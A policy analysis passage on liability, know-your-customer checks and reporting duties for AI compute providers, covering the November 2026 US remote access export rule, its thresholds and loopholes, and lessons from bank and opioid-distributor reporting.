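The main objection to heavy liability is that sellers will drop any customer who looks risky, because refusing them is quicker and safer for the seller than checking them.

In the model, a provider under strict liability with a $400 million fine would check a group of applicants and serve those who pass, as long as fewer than about 27% of the group were bad. Above that share, it would refuse the whole group, including the honest applicants. The cutoff would be much lower for small customers. If a self-serve account brings in a margin of $2,000 a year and a bad user could also do $20 million of harm, the provider would refuse any group in which more than about one applicant in 3,000 was bad. Most small customers can't do nearly that much damage with a few chips, but a fine set without regard to this could still cut them off.

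Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that a gatekeeper that may have to pay for its clients' wrongs charges all of them more, and that the increase may drive away only the law-abiding ones, as in Hua and Spier's model of platforms. In the model, strict liability adds about 4% to a large customer's bill even if the provider checks, which is unlikely to drive many honest companies out of a market with so few spare chips. The increase would be much larger if the provider passed on its fines instead of checking. Hamdani also expects greater liability to make gatekeepers monitor their clients, so higher prices are not its only effect.

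Banks provide some evidence of this. They have closed the accounts of charities that work in war zones and of small money-transfer companies, a practice known as de-risking. The banks in the email experiment also avoided some risky-looking shell companies instead of checking them more closely. The experiment did not vary the banks' liability, so it can't show that fear of fines was the cause.

Compute sellers have already reacted similarly. The Nvidia sellers' ban on renting to Chinese firms goes further than the November 2026 rule requires.

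A safe harbour can reduce this problem. If the law frees a provider from liability once it has carried out specified checks, the provider can serve a risky but lawful group without fearing liability for the few bad customers it misses. In the model, it would then have no reason to refuse the group. But those customers' victims would bear the loss, and the provider would have no reason to do more than the law specified. The trade group's proposal to accept two unanswered emails as an effort to identify owners would have been a very bad safe harbour, because a provider could have qualified without learning who the owners were.

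Tuch considers a proposal to give financial gatekeepers immunity if they report their suspicions about a client to a regulator and continue to act in good faith. If courts interpret the immunity narrowly, a report could increase a gatekeeper's liability, because it proves that the gatekeeper had seen a red flag and should have investigated further. If they interpret it broadly, the gatekeeper can file a report and stop investigating. Tuch still supports the proposal, partly because a duty to report mere suspicions makes it harder for gatekeepers to remain deliberately ignorant.

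For compute, a partial discount such as the cut from $400 million to $100 million would give the provider less reason to refuse everyone from a suspect country. The provider would still pay something for customers it missed, so it would have a reason to improve its checks. A lower fine for small accounts would help the customers most likely to lose service.

### Why victims would struggle to sue

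Private lawsuits could in principle provide the same incentive without government action, but someone harmed by a cyberattack would have to show which AI model the attacker used, where the attacker trained or ran it, and that a proper check would have stopped the rental. The provider holds most of the evidence. A breach of export controls may have no individual victim who could sue.

American courts are also reluctant to hold a company responsible for what strangers do with a widely available service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their platforms. A compute provider that negotiated a large contract with an attacker would be more closely involved than Twitter was, but victims would still have to prove much more than that the provider failed to check its customer.

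Even a city with its own lawyers can spend years on preliminary questions. Chicago sued Westforth Sports, an Indiana gun shop, for selling hundreds of guns to people who were buying them for others. The shop argued that Illinois courts had no jurisdiction over it, and the Supreme Court did not decline to hear its appeal until May 2026, according to Everytown Law's *Chicago Sues Westforth Sports for Selling Hundreds of Guns to Straw Purchasers*. Everytown Law, which campaigns against gun violence, also reports that the shop decided to close after the lawsuit exposed its practices, so a case can affect a seller before any court awards damages. People harmed by a compute customer would probably face the same dispute over jurisdiction if the provider were a Malaysian neocloud, and they would also have trouble collecting the money abroad.

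## How does the US rule of November 2026 make sellers ask who rents the compute?

The remote access rule makes a neocloud's supply of chips depend on its customer checks. A company that sells advanced chips to a foreign data centre must now find out how that data centre checks its own customers. If the data centre can't or won't say, the law presumes the seller knows the chips will serve companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The seller then needs a licence. A neocloud that has never asked who its customers are can therefore lose its supplier even if none of those customers has done harm.

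### How renting escaped the export rules

BIS first advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was outside the EAR, and it repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

This advice mattered much more once BIS began to control AI chips in 2022. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to chips going "to or for" any company from a restricted country. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the aim was to stop such companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries. But BIS did not say whether a chip sent to a Malaysian data centre was "for" the Chinese company that would rent it. Demand for advanced chips then fell in China and rose in nearby countries (National Law Review, 2026), and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia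 and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers.

The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in January 2025, days before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for some countries. It would also have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. A buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

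The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In guidance published the same month, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 7,000 H100s. BIS also warned that renting out chips to train a model could require a licence if the provider knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rentals to Chinese companies continued.

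Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration was still making many of the abandoned rule's KYC demands in individual deals, as a condition for access to more chips.

Meanwhile, Congress considered changing the law. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access to chips. The Senate version's sponsors include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, the day before BIS's rule took effect.

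The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote that rule, not BIS, according to BIS (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

### Who needs a licence?

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a shipment or transfer needs a licence when all of the following are true:

- it involves an advanced AI chip that BIS controls, a server containing one, or related software or technology;
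- it is going to a data centre outside the United States;
- the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for restricted-country companies;
- the person making the shipment or transfer knows this, or is aware that it is highly probable.

BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual exceptions from export licensing don't apply.

The exporter must comply first, followed by anyone who resells the chips abroad. A foreign server maker can't avoid the rule by building the chips into its own product. Foreign goods with only a small share of American parts ordinarily fall outside the EAR, but BIS has removed that exemption for sellers who know that a data centre will use the goods in a restricted way.

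The data centre's operator can also need a licence after delivery, if it starts renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies. BIS counts this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale notes that this covers operators that had no part in importing the chips, as well as American companies' data centres abroad. A supplier that ships without a licence generally has to warn the recipient about the licence requirement and tell it to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

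BIS can also notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain items or customers, after which the company can no longer say it didn't know.

### Counting to 12 million

Suppose a Chinese-owned company wants to rent some of the 2,000 H100s in a Japanese data centre. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit of 12,000,000 equals 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips, and the 758th chip crosses it.

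BIS also says its 2023 rule already covered a data centre if a restricted-country company used more than half of the centre's computing power. The table applies both tests.

| H100s rented to the Chinese-owned company | Total TPP | Share of the data centre | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 11.1 million | 35% | No | No |
| 760 | 12.03 million | 38% | Yes | No |
| 1,100 | 17.4 million | 55% | Yes | Yes |

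If the customer already rents 700 chips and asks for 60 more, the operator needs a licence before it agrees. If it supplies the extra 60, its own suppliers may need a licence even for chips meant for its Japanese customers, because the rule as worded covers chips going to a data centre that serves restricted-country companies above the limit.

The 50% test is stricter than the TPP test for data centres with fewer than about 1,500 H100s. A data centre with 1,000 H100s could rent 600 to one company and stay below the TPP threshold, at 9.5 million TPP, but that company would be using 60% of its capacity.

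At Nebius's price of $4.50 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $30 million. Working at 40% of their maximum speed, they could perform just under 10²⁵ operations in that time. With newer chips, far fewer are enough. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s, or four of its GB300 racks, exceed the limit.

Most of the large rentals that reporters have uncovered are far above the limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total about 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit, and INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia total about 83 million if they are B200s. A single eight-chip server like Shenzhen University's would reach about 1% of the limit.

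The limit applies to capacity, regardless of how long it is rented. Renting 5,000 H100s for a weekend would apparently exceed it, but renting 700 for five years would not, even though the longer rental allows far more computation.

It also applies to each data centre, or group of linked ones, rather than to each customer's total. A Chinese company could rent 7,000 H100s, 700 from each of ten unconnected providers, without any provider crossing the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model on chips spread out like this, but it could easily use them to run finished models.

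### Linked sites and hidden customers

A provider can't stay below the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. Data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole". So 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka, run as one pool, would total 12.7 million TPP. Many cloud companies run their sites this way, and Morrison Foerster suggests they consider separating the chips that serve restricted-country companies from the rest.

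Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the rule does not clearly settle whether a neocloud must add up what it rents to separate Chinese customers. Tamarind, the invented Dublin start-up with a parent in Shenzhen, rents 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP. If its neocloud also rents 300 to an unrelated Chinese company, the two rentals together exceed the limit. A cautious neocloud would add them up, because the licence requirement refers to "companies" in the plural, but it can do so only if it has traced Tamarind's owners.

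The rule also covers indirect access, so using a reseller doesn't exempt Tamarind. According to BIS's explanation, the rule can cover even a customer with no Chinese owners if that customer trains AI models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them or provides models to such a company.

The last of these could cover a lot of ordinary business. Suppose a French developer rents 2,000 H100s in Japan and licenses its finished model to a Chinese retailer. The arrangement might need a licence even though the retailer never uses the chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says this part of the rule increases the customer checking required. A provider can't see its customers' sales contracts, so it will probably ask them to promise that they don't supply companies like the retailer.

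### What does the chip seller have to find out?

Under BIS's general guidance, an exporter that sees no red flag has no duty to check what its customer says. The new rule changes this for chips going to foreign data centres. To show that it lacked knowledge, an exporter must obtain enough information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether any customer is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in the restricted countries.

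If a data centre refuses to answer or can't, this creates a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", and the exporter has to resolve it before going ahead. This closes most of the loophole in a rule based only on what the exporter knows, because staying ignorant now has the same legal result as knowing.

The ownership checks are broader than the licence requirement. A company counts towards the 12 million only if it is headquartered in a restricted country or has its ultimate parent there. The checks must also look for partial ownership and for control without ownership, because BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. BIS doesn't give a minimum shareholding, so a data centre operator might be unsure whether to report a customer that is 1% owned by a Chinese fund.

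In Tamarind's case, the question is much better than the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which was about individuals and might have recorded only a chief executive's address. A truthful answer would reveal the parent company in Shenzhen. But the neocloud would need the reseller's ownership papers, and the server maker would need the neocloud to pass on what it learned.

It is uncertain how much a data centre must tell the exporter about its customer checks. The exporter could ask for a description of the data centre's methods, or for the results of its checks on every large customer. A description is easier to provide and keeps customers' names confidential, but a neocloud might not follow the procedure it describes. The results are much more useful to BIS, but neoclouds may hesitate to show their customer lists to Nvidia, on which they depend for chips and sometimes for financing.

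The presumption also applies mainly at the time of a sale. A neocloud that has all the chips it needs no longer has a supplier asking questions. It still needs a licence if it knowingly goes over the limit, but investigators would have to show that knowledge without relying on the presumption.

### Contracts signed before the rule

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the data centre must have the licence by then, so an application isn't enough.

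BIS does not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means more than 12 million TPP, the limit for new transactions.

It isn't obvious what a data centre would violate by continuing to serve a customer under an old contract without a licence, since this may involve no new shipment and no change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. The stated consequence of having no licence is "future export restrictions", which in practice is a threat to stop the data centre from getting more chips.

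That threat is strong only for a provider that plans to grow. Tencent's provider in Japan has a $1.2 billion contract, and if it expected to buy no more American chips, it might prefer to keep the contract and challenge BIS to find a legal basis for punishing it. But most neoclouds will need new chips within a few years, and their lenders will want them to have a licence anyway.

### The exemption for recommendations

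Companies such as ByteDance use AI chips to choose which videos to show people. The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. BIS says these systems do not pose the same security threat as other uses. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS.

The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. Above the limit, ByteDance could therefore rent chips to rank videos for TikTok but not to train a chatbot. It would also have to keep the two uses separate, because the exemption requires exclusive use.

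The exemption gives customers a reason to describe their work as recommendation, and a provider would have trouble verifying that description. Nobody has shown that a provider could reliably tell a recommender from a language model when a customer is trying to disguise one as the other. Honest customers may also struggle to classify their work as companies add generative models to their recommendation tools.

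### Five countries and one large gap

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS believes chips are unusually likely to be diverted from these countries, and it can add others to the list. When it reviews an application, it will consider how well the country controls its own exports and works with American investigators.

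Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

A Malaysian neocloud now needs a licence for every order, even if all its customers are Malaysian, while Microsoft can bring the same chips into Malaysia after its supplier promises to file a form. But Microsoft and Oracle have no such advantage when they choose customers. Oracle, like anyone else, needs a licence if its data centre in Johor serves ByteDance above the 12 million limit.

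Data centres in the United States fall outside both parts of the rule, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported and the rule covers only transfers within a foreign country. A Chinese company that needs a licence to rent 758 H100s in Japan could apparently still rent 50,000 in Texas without one.

American authorities can more easily search a data centre in Texas, or order it to hand over records, than one abroad. But its provider still has no general duty to find out who its customers are, because the Commerce Department never finished its 2024 proposal. The Remote Access Security Act could fill this gap, since it is meant to control remote access wherever the chips are.

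### Did BIS have the power to do this?

WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports all of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports, but the rule seems to extend that power to a service that foreign companies provide abroad. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. A company fighting a penalty would certainly raise this.

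BIS can reply that it is regulating chips, as it always has. Its controls have long depended on who will use a product and for what, and its regulations already treat a change of end use abroad as a kind of transfer. This argument is strong when Nvidia ships a chip to a data centre it knows will serve Tencent. It is weaker when an operator that has owned the chips for years gives a new customer access to them, and weakest for old contracts under which nothing changes.

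Even more controversially, BIS now says that the 2023 restriction on chips "for" a restricted-country company "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments to that company. In its view, the restriction also covered chips that such a company bought through someone else, or for which it was the main remote user. It says companies that broke the restriction should report themselves.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments contestable, and National Law Review objects that BIS is making the ban retroactive. Both have good grounds, because BIS had advised since 2009 that renting was not an export, and the 2023 rule did not mention a 50% test. Companies signed billion-dollar contracts on that understanding.

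BIS has a better argument about purchases. If a Chinese company pays for the machines before they arrive, BIS can reasonably say the exporter shipped them "for" that company. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary paid Megaspeed deposits close to the full price of the hardware, which may be a similar case. The 50% test for ordinary tenants has much less support in the earlier texts.

The demand for self-reporting will lead some providers to avoid searching their old files. A provider that searches may discover that a Chinese company used 60% of its capacity in 2024, and it must then decide whether to report a rental that its lawyers had said was legal. BIS could reduce this problem by promising not to punish providers for rentals that followed its published advice.

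### Can BIS enforce it?

Enforcement looks difficult because an inspector in Johor has to rely on the provider's own records to learn who used the chips, and foreign governments have no duty to help. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce American export controls but doesn't want to become a route around them, according to The Insider's *Крупные банки начали проверять дата-центры в Юго-Восточной Азии*.

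BIS is relying partly on pressure, saying it will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. Malaysia has already advised its data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven US-blacklisted companies, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice covers only those companies, not rentals in general, but it applies to landlords who normally have no reason to ask who uses their buildings.

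Private companies may do more of the checking than either government. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks have been asking data centre clients, particularly neoclouds, to say who uses their chips and to prove that they comply with the new rule, according to NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*. Lenders have also stopped work on a $480 million loan that would have paid for Nvidia chips for ByteDance, The Insider reports.

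A bank has good reason to ask who rents the compute, because a neocloud that loses its largest customer or its chip supplier may not be able to repay its loan. Banks can also keep asking after the chips arrive, when the supplier has largely lost its leverage, because most loans last for years and require the borrower to obey the law. But they will ask much less of a provider that has little debt, and a false answer can deceive a bank as easily as it can Nvidia.

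### Will customers buy Chinese chips instead?

Opponents of export controls argue that the controls create customers for Chinese chip makers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this argument for years. If ByteDance can't rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it may buy from Huawei, whose engineers will learn from the extra business and improve their products. Malaysian neoclouds that don't want to wait for licences might also buy from Huawei.

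The rule's effect depends mainly on whether Chinese chip makers are limited by demand or by production capacity. If they could easily produce more chips, the rule would mostly move sales from Nvidia to Huawei. If their factories are already full, Chinese companies would have less computing power, at least for a while.

Replacing the rentals would probably take time. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents of compute and that about 1.8 million are installed in China. To replace the rentals completely, suppliers would have to increase the compute installed in China by more than half. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, which is one way to add that compute.

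The argument is stronger over five or ten years. A chip maker that knows it will have customers can borrow money for new factories, and programmers who get used to its software may not switch back.

But Chinese companies have options besides Huawei. They can apply for a licence to buy Nvidia's H200, rent computing power in the United States, or rent it in smaller amounts. Each option makes a large switch to Chinese chips less likely. Each also makes the rule less effective at limiting China's computing power, except where officials refuse a licence.

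### Whose incentives change?

Chip sellers face the largest change. Before the rule, Nvidia or a server maker could sell to a foreign neocloud without knowing who rented the machines, and finding out could only lose it the sale. Now it has to ask before it can ship safely. It still profits from every sale, so it may accept answers with little detail, but it has to keep them, and BIS can demand to see them.

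A neocloud that doesn't check its customers is now much more likely to be penalized. A fine depends on someone tracing harm back to a bad customer, but a supplier that asks all its buyers about their customers will find missing checks every time one of them places an order.

In the earlier model of a seller's decision, thorough checks on 50 applicants cost about $3.4 million. Another 1,000 H100s would earn a neocloud about $3.2 million a year at the 8% operating margin in McKinsey's example. By this rough calculation, a neocloud that plans to add several thousand chips should prefer to check its applicants, even if it doesn't care about the harm they do. It could spend far less by tracing owners only for large customers.

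Refusing anyone who might be Chinese may be cheaper still for a neocloud, and some Nvidia sellers already demand it. BIS is vague about small shareholdings and combined customers, which encourages such refusals.

The rule affects resellers mostly through their contracts. A reseller that owns no chips has no chip supplier to lose, but the neocloud it buys from will need the reseller's ownership records and may stop dealing with it if it keeps none.

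The rule requires questions only about ownership or control from China, Macau and about twenty other countries under a US arms embargo. It gives nobody a new reason to look for other kinds of bad customer. A neocloud that checks only what the rule requires would not flag a criminal from Nebraska who rents chips under false names, or an American company preparing a cyberattack.

The rule also gives companies from restricted countries a reason to hide. While large rentals were legal, Tencent had no need to hide from its Japanese provider. A company in Tencent's position might now rent through a firm like Tamarind, so providers will have to find owners who are trying much harder to stay hidden.

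## What do reporting duties add?

A customer that one neocloud refuses can apply to another the same afternoon, and the second provider doesn't know what the first one found. If providers must report what they find to the government, and not just refuse the customer, it can act on the information, warn other providers or compare it with their reports.

The comparison matters most when a customer splits its rentals among providers, for example by renting 700 H100s from each of ten providers to stay below the remote access rule's limit. If every provider had to report foreign rentals of more than 500 chips and name the customer's ultimate parent, an official could add up the ten reports and find 7,000 chips.

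Investigators can already ask US banks, through the Treasury bureau FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a suspect. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts requests about 6,883 people and organisations, sent to nearly 14,000 financial institutions. The requests produced 64,259 matches, more than nine per suspect. Officials could similarly ask compute providers whether they hold accounts for the Shenzhen parent of Tamarind, the invented Dublin start-up.

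Reporting a customer also costs a provider less than refusing one. In the earlier model of a seller's decision, turning away a bad customer costs the seller a $2 million margin. A report may take only some staff time if the provider can keep the customer until officials respond. But the customer keeps its chips in the meantime, so a provider that sees an attack under way should also cut the customer off.

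Finally, a reporting duty makes it an offence not to report a suspicious order. If inspectors find an obviously suspicious order in a provider's files and no report of it, they can penalise the provider without showing that the customer caused any harm.

### What sets off a report?

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Banks report cash transactions above $10,000 | Customers split their business to stay below the line |
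| Suspicion | Banks file suspicious activity reports | Sellers can report too much or too little |
| An incident | A provider reports an attack launched from its machines | The harm has already begun |
| The company's own violation | An exporter discloses an illegal sale in return for a lower penalty | Silence may be cheaper |
| An employee's tip | A salesperson reports the employer for a reward | Few employees may take the risk |

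Officials can easily check whether a company has met a reporting duty based on a size threshold. A duty based on suspicion covers customers who stay below that threshold, but it depends on the company's judgement. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, says lawmakers deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that money launderers could not learn a simple rule and avoid it.

Congress is considering a duty of this second kind for chip makers. The Chip Security Act would require them to share credible information about chips diverted to restricted buyers, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. The duty concerns where the chips are, so it would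 add little information about who rents them.

### The 2024 plan to report large training runs

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which never took effect, included a reporting duty as well as identity checks. A US provider would have had to report any deal with a foreign customer that "results or could result" in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty would have begun when the provider had "knowledge" of such a deal, which the Bureau of Industry and Security said included cases where the provider should have known.

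The provider then had 15 calendar days to report. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its American provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the deal. Signing a contract could count as the deal, so some reports would have arrived before training started. If the provider learned of the training only later, much of a 90-day run might already have passed.

Besides the customer's identity, owners and payment details, the report had to include:

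- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- its expected start and completion dates;
- information on training practices;
- how the customer protected the trained model, and any serious thefts or other security failures in the previous four years.

A provider can estimate the first item from its billing records. It would have to ask the customer for most of the rest, then certify that the whole report was true and complete.

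In the proposal's examples, a company that trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in someone else's building would have to report, but the landlord would not. An American company that invests in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits would also have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them for such a model.

The department left the technical conditions for a reportable model to later rules, so the most important number, the compute threshold, was missing. Tim Fist, then at the think tank CNAS, pointed this out in Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024). The table assumes the department would have chosen 10²⁶ operations, as in the 2023 executive order.

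| Rental | Would the government have received a report? |
|---|---|
| ByteDance, on Oracle's chips in the United States | Yes, if it trained a large enough model |
| Tencent, on a Japanese provider's own chips | No, because the provider was not American |
| Tamarind, on 500 H100s from an American neocloud | No, because a year's useful work is only about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Charles Parks, the cryptocurrency miner from Nebraska | No, because he was American and trained nothing |
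| A foreign hacker with one rented server | No |

Under the reporting duty, the government would have learned of a few very large foreign projects on American machines. By now it might have missed some of those, because some leading models take fewer operations to train than the threshold of 10²⁶.

Fist also pointed out that a customer rich enough to pay for such a run could fake its identity. Even then, the report would record the size and dates of the run, which are harder to fake.

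### Mostly false alarms

Suppose that compute providers have 100,000 customers and 100 of them are bad. A warning system flags 90% of the bad customers and only 2% of the honest ones. It produces

0.90 × 100 = 90 correct reports and 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false ones.

Only about 4% of the reports are correct. The system rarely makes a mistake about any one customer, but there are so many honest customers that the 2% it wrongly reports far outnumber the bad ones. If each report takes an investigator two days, the government needs about 19 investigators, who spend nearly all their time on honest companies.

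The same system does much better in a group with a larger share of bad customers:

| Customers covered | Bad ones among them | Correct reports | False reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, of every size | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 1,000 that rent the most chips | 20 | 18 | about 20 | 48% |
| 100 of those with hidden owners | 10 | 9 | about 2 | 83% |

The numbers of bad customers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the narrower group contains proportionally more of them. Limiting reports to the 1,000 largest customers leaves out 80 of the 100 bad ones. That is acceptable if a government wants to know who trains large models, but it is a poor choice against hackers.

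Combining reports can also reduce false alarms. If two providers with such systems independently flag the same customer, the chance that the customer is bad rises from 4% to about 67%. Their mistakes probably won't be independent, though. If both providers distrust young companies with foreign owners, for example, they will flag the same honest start-up.

### When higher fines make reports worthless

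The seller partly chooses the 2% false-alarm rate, and penalties affect it. In Takáts's model, a bank that checks a transaction gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank can file a report, but a short report can't convey everything the bank knows. The government uses the reports to decide what to investigate. It fines the bank for laundering it failed to report, but never for reporting an honest transaction.

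A simplified version for compute uses the earlier assumption that 2% of applicants are bad. The provider's check gives the right signal 90% of the time, for good and bad customers alike. The chance that a customer is bad is then:

- with a suspicious signal, (0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 15.5%;
- with a clean signal, (0.02 × 0.1) ÷ (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9) = 0.23%.

Filing a report costs the provider $1,000, and the government discovers 5% of the bad customers that nobody reports. The provider files whenever

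chance that the customer is bad × 5% × fine > $1,000.

| Fine for a missed case | Whom the provider reports | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $129,000 | Nobody | No reports |
| $129,000 to $8.8 million | Customers with a suspicious signal | 15.5% |
| Above $8.8 million | Everybody | 2% |

If the fine for failing to report a bad customer is above $8.8 million, the provider reports every customer, and the government learns nothing about which ones to investigate. Takáts calls this crying wolf. The fines that would make a provider check its customers in the earlier examples, $97 million and $400 million, are far above that level. Lawmakers who want fines that large for serving bad customers should therefore set a separate, much lower fine for failing to report them.

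Takáts also suggests charging for each report. In the example, a $10,000 fee would raise the point at which the provider reports everybody, from $8.8 million to about $97 million.

Takáts's most surprising result is that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate it harder, which already raises the bank's risk of being fined. Under the standard formula for liability, harm divided by the chance of detection, fines rise with harm. The results differ because Takáts treats the bank as an honest informant that earns nothing from the launderer. A compute provider that expects to lose a $2 million customer by reporting it needs a stronger incentive.

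The 2024 proposal had some of the features that lead to over-reporting. Providers would have faced penalties for failing to report a training run that "could" happen, but none for an unnecessary report. But few foreign customers rent enough chips to train a very large model, and officials could read all of a few dozen reports. Over-reporting would therefore do much less damage here than in a system that receives millions of reports.

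### Do investigators use what banks send them?

Takáts found the US evidence consistent with his model. Fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Other changes could explain this, since prosecutors had new priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

Better evidence comes from Italy, where *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared how banks reported before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. An inspector can see whether a bank examined its customers, whereas a bank can avoid a fine for missed cases by filing any report, careful or not. This favours inspecting compute providers over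 simply raising the fine.

US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. FinCEN publishes several measures of how investigators use them:

- The tax authority's criminal investigators opened 11.7% of their cases because of a bank filing, usually a suspicious activity report.
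- Among the cases they recommended for prosecution from 2023 to 2025, 88.6% had at least one filing about the main suspect.
- In the FBI's programme on complex financial crime, suspicious activity or cash reports were linked to 38.8% of active investigations.

The first figure is the most informative, because it counts cases that a filing started. The other two include cases that investigators would have opened anyway. Subjects of the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists appeared in about 20,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 0.4% of the total. This suggests that investigators follow up only a small share closely. The rest may still be useful, since other agencies search them too and an old report can help years later.

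The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much activity they cover. In an analysis of suspected human smuggling, banks and similar institutions filed about 3% of the reports, but those reports covered 61% of the dollar value, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). FinCEN found patterns across the filings, such as payments along migration routes, that a single institution would have trouble seeing.

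### Opioid distributors that stayed silent

American drug distributors made the opposite mistake. Since 1971, federal rules have required them to tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about suspicious orders for controlled drugs, including orders of unusual size or frequency. Distributors earned money on every order, while other people bore the harm from addiction.

McKesson, one of the largest drug distributors, agreed to pay $13.25 million in 2008 over its failure to report suspicious orders, and $150 million in 2017. The Justice Department said that McKesson's Colorado operation had processed more than 1.6 million orders in about five years and reported 16 of them as suspicious. Some warning signs were obvious. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years.

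A likely reason distributors did not report suspicious orders is that a report put the sale at risk. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2017 that a distributor that finds an order suspicious must not ship it unless an investigation removes the suspicion. A compute provider under a similar rule would have the same reason to avoid noticing red flags. Letting the provider serve a reported customer until officials reply would remove much of that reason, but the customer could do harm in the meantime.

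The government also failed to use the information it had. Distributors reported their opioid sales to a national database, so the DEA could have added up deliveries to each pharmacy. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had responded slowly and made poor use of its data, and that many reports of suspicious orders had stayed in local offices. Reports from compute providers would likewise be of little use without staff to read them and a central place to combine them.

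The largest costs came much later, in 2022, when the three biggest distributors completed a settlement with states and local governments worth up to $21 billion over 18 years. Few of the managers who had approved the orders were likely to pay any of it.

### Secrecy, privacy and lawsuits

US law forbids banks from telling customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report, because a criminal who is warned can move the money and destroy evidence. The law also protects banks from customer lawsuits over the report.

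A compute provider would want the same protection before reporting that a $30 million customer might be a front for a foreign military. The 2024 proposal's section on training reports contained neither rule, and the department would probably have needed Congress to grant immunity. Secrecy matters less when a rental's size triggers the report, since an honest customer can read in its contract that the provider reports all large rentals to the government.

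Keeping a report secret can conflict with refusing service, because a customer whose account suddenly closes will guess why. Officials may therefore want a provider to keep serving a suspect while they watch, and the provider will want written permission to do so.

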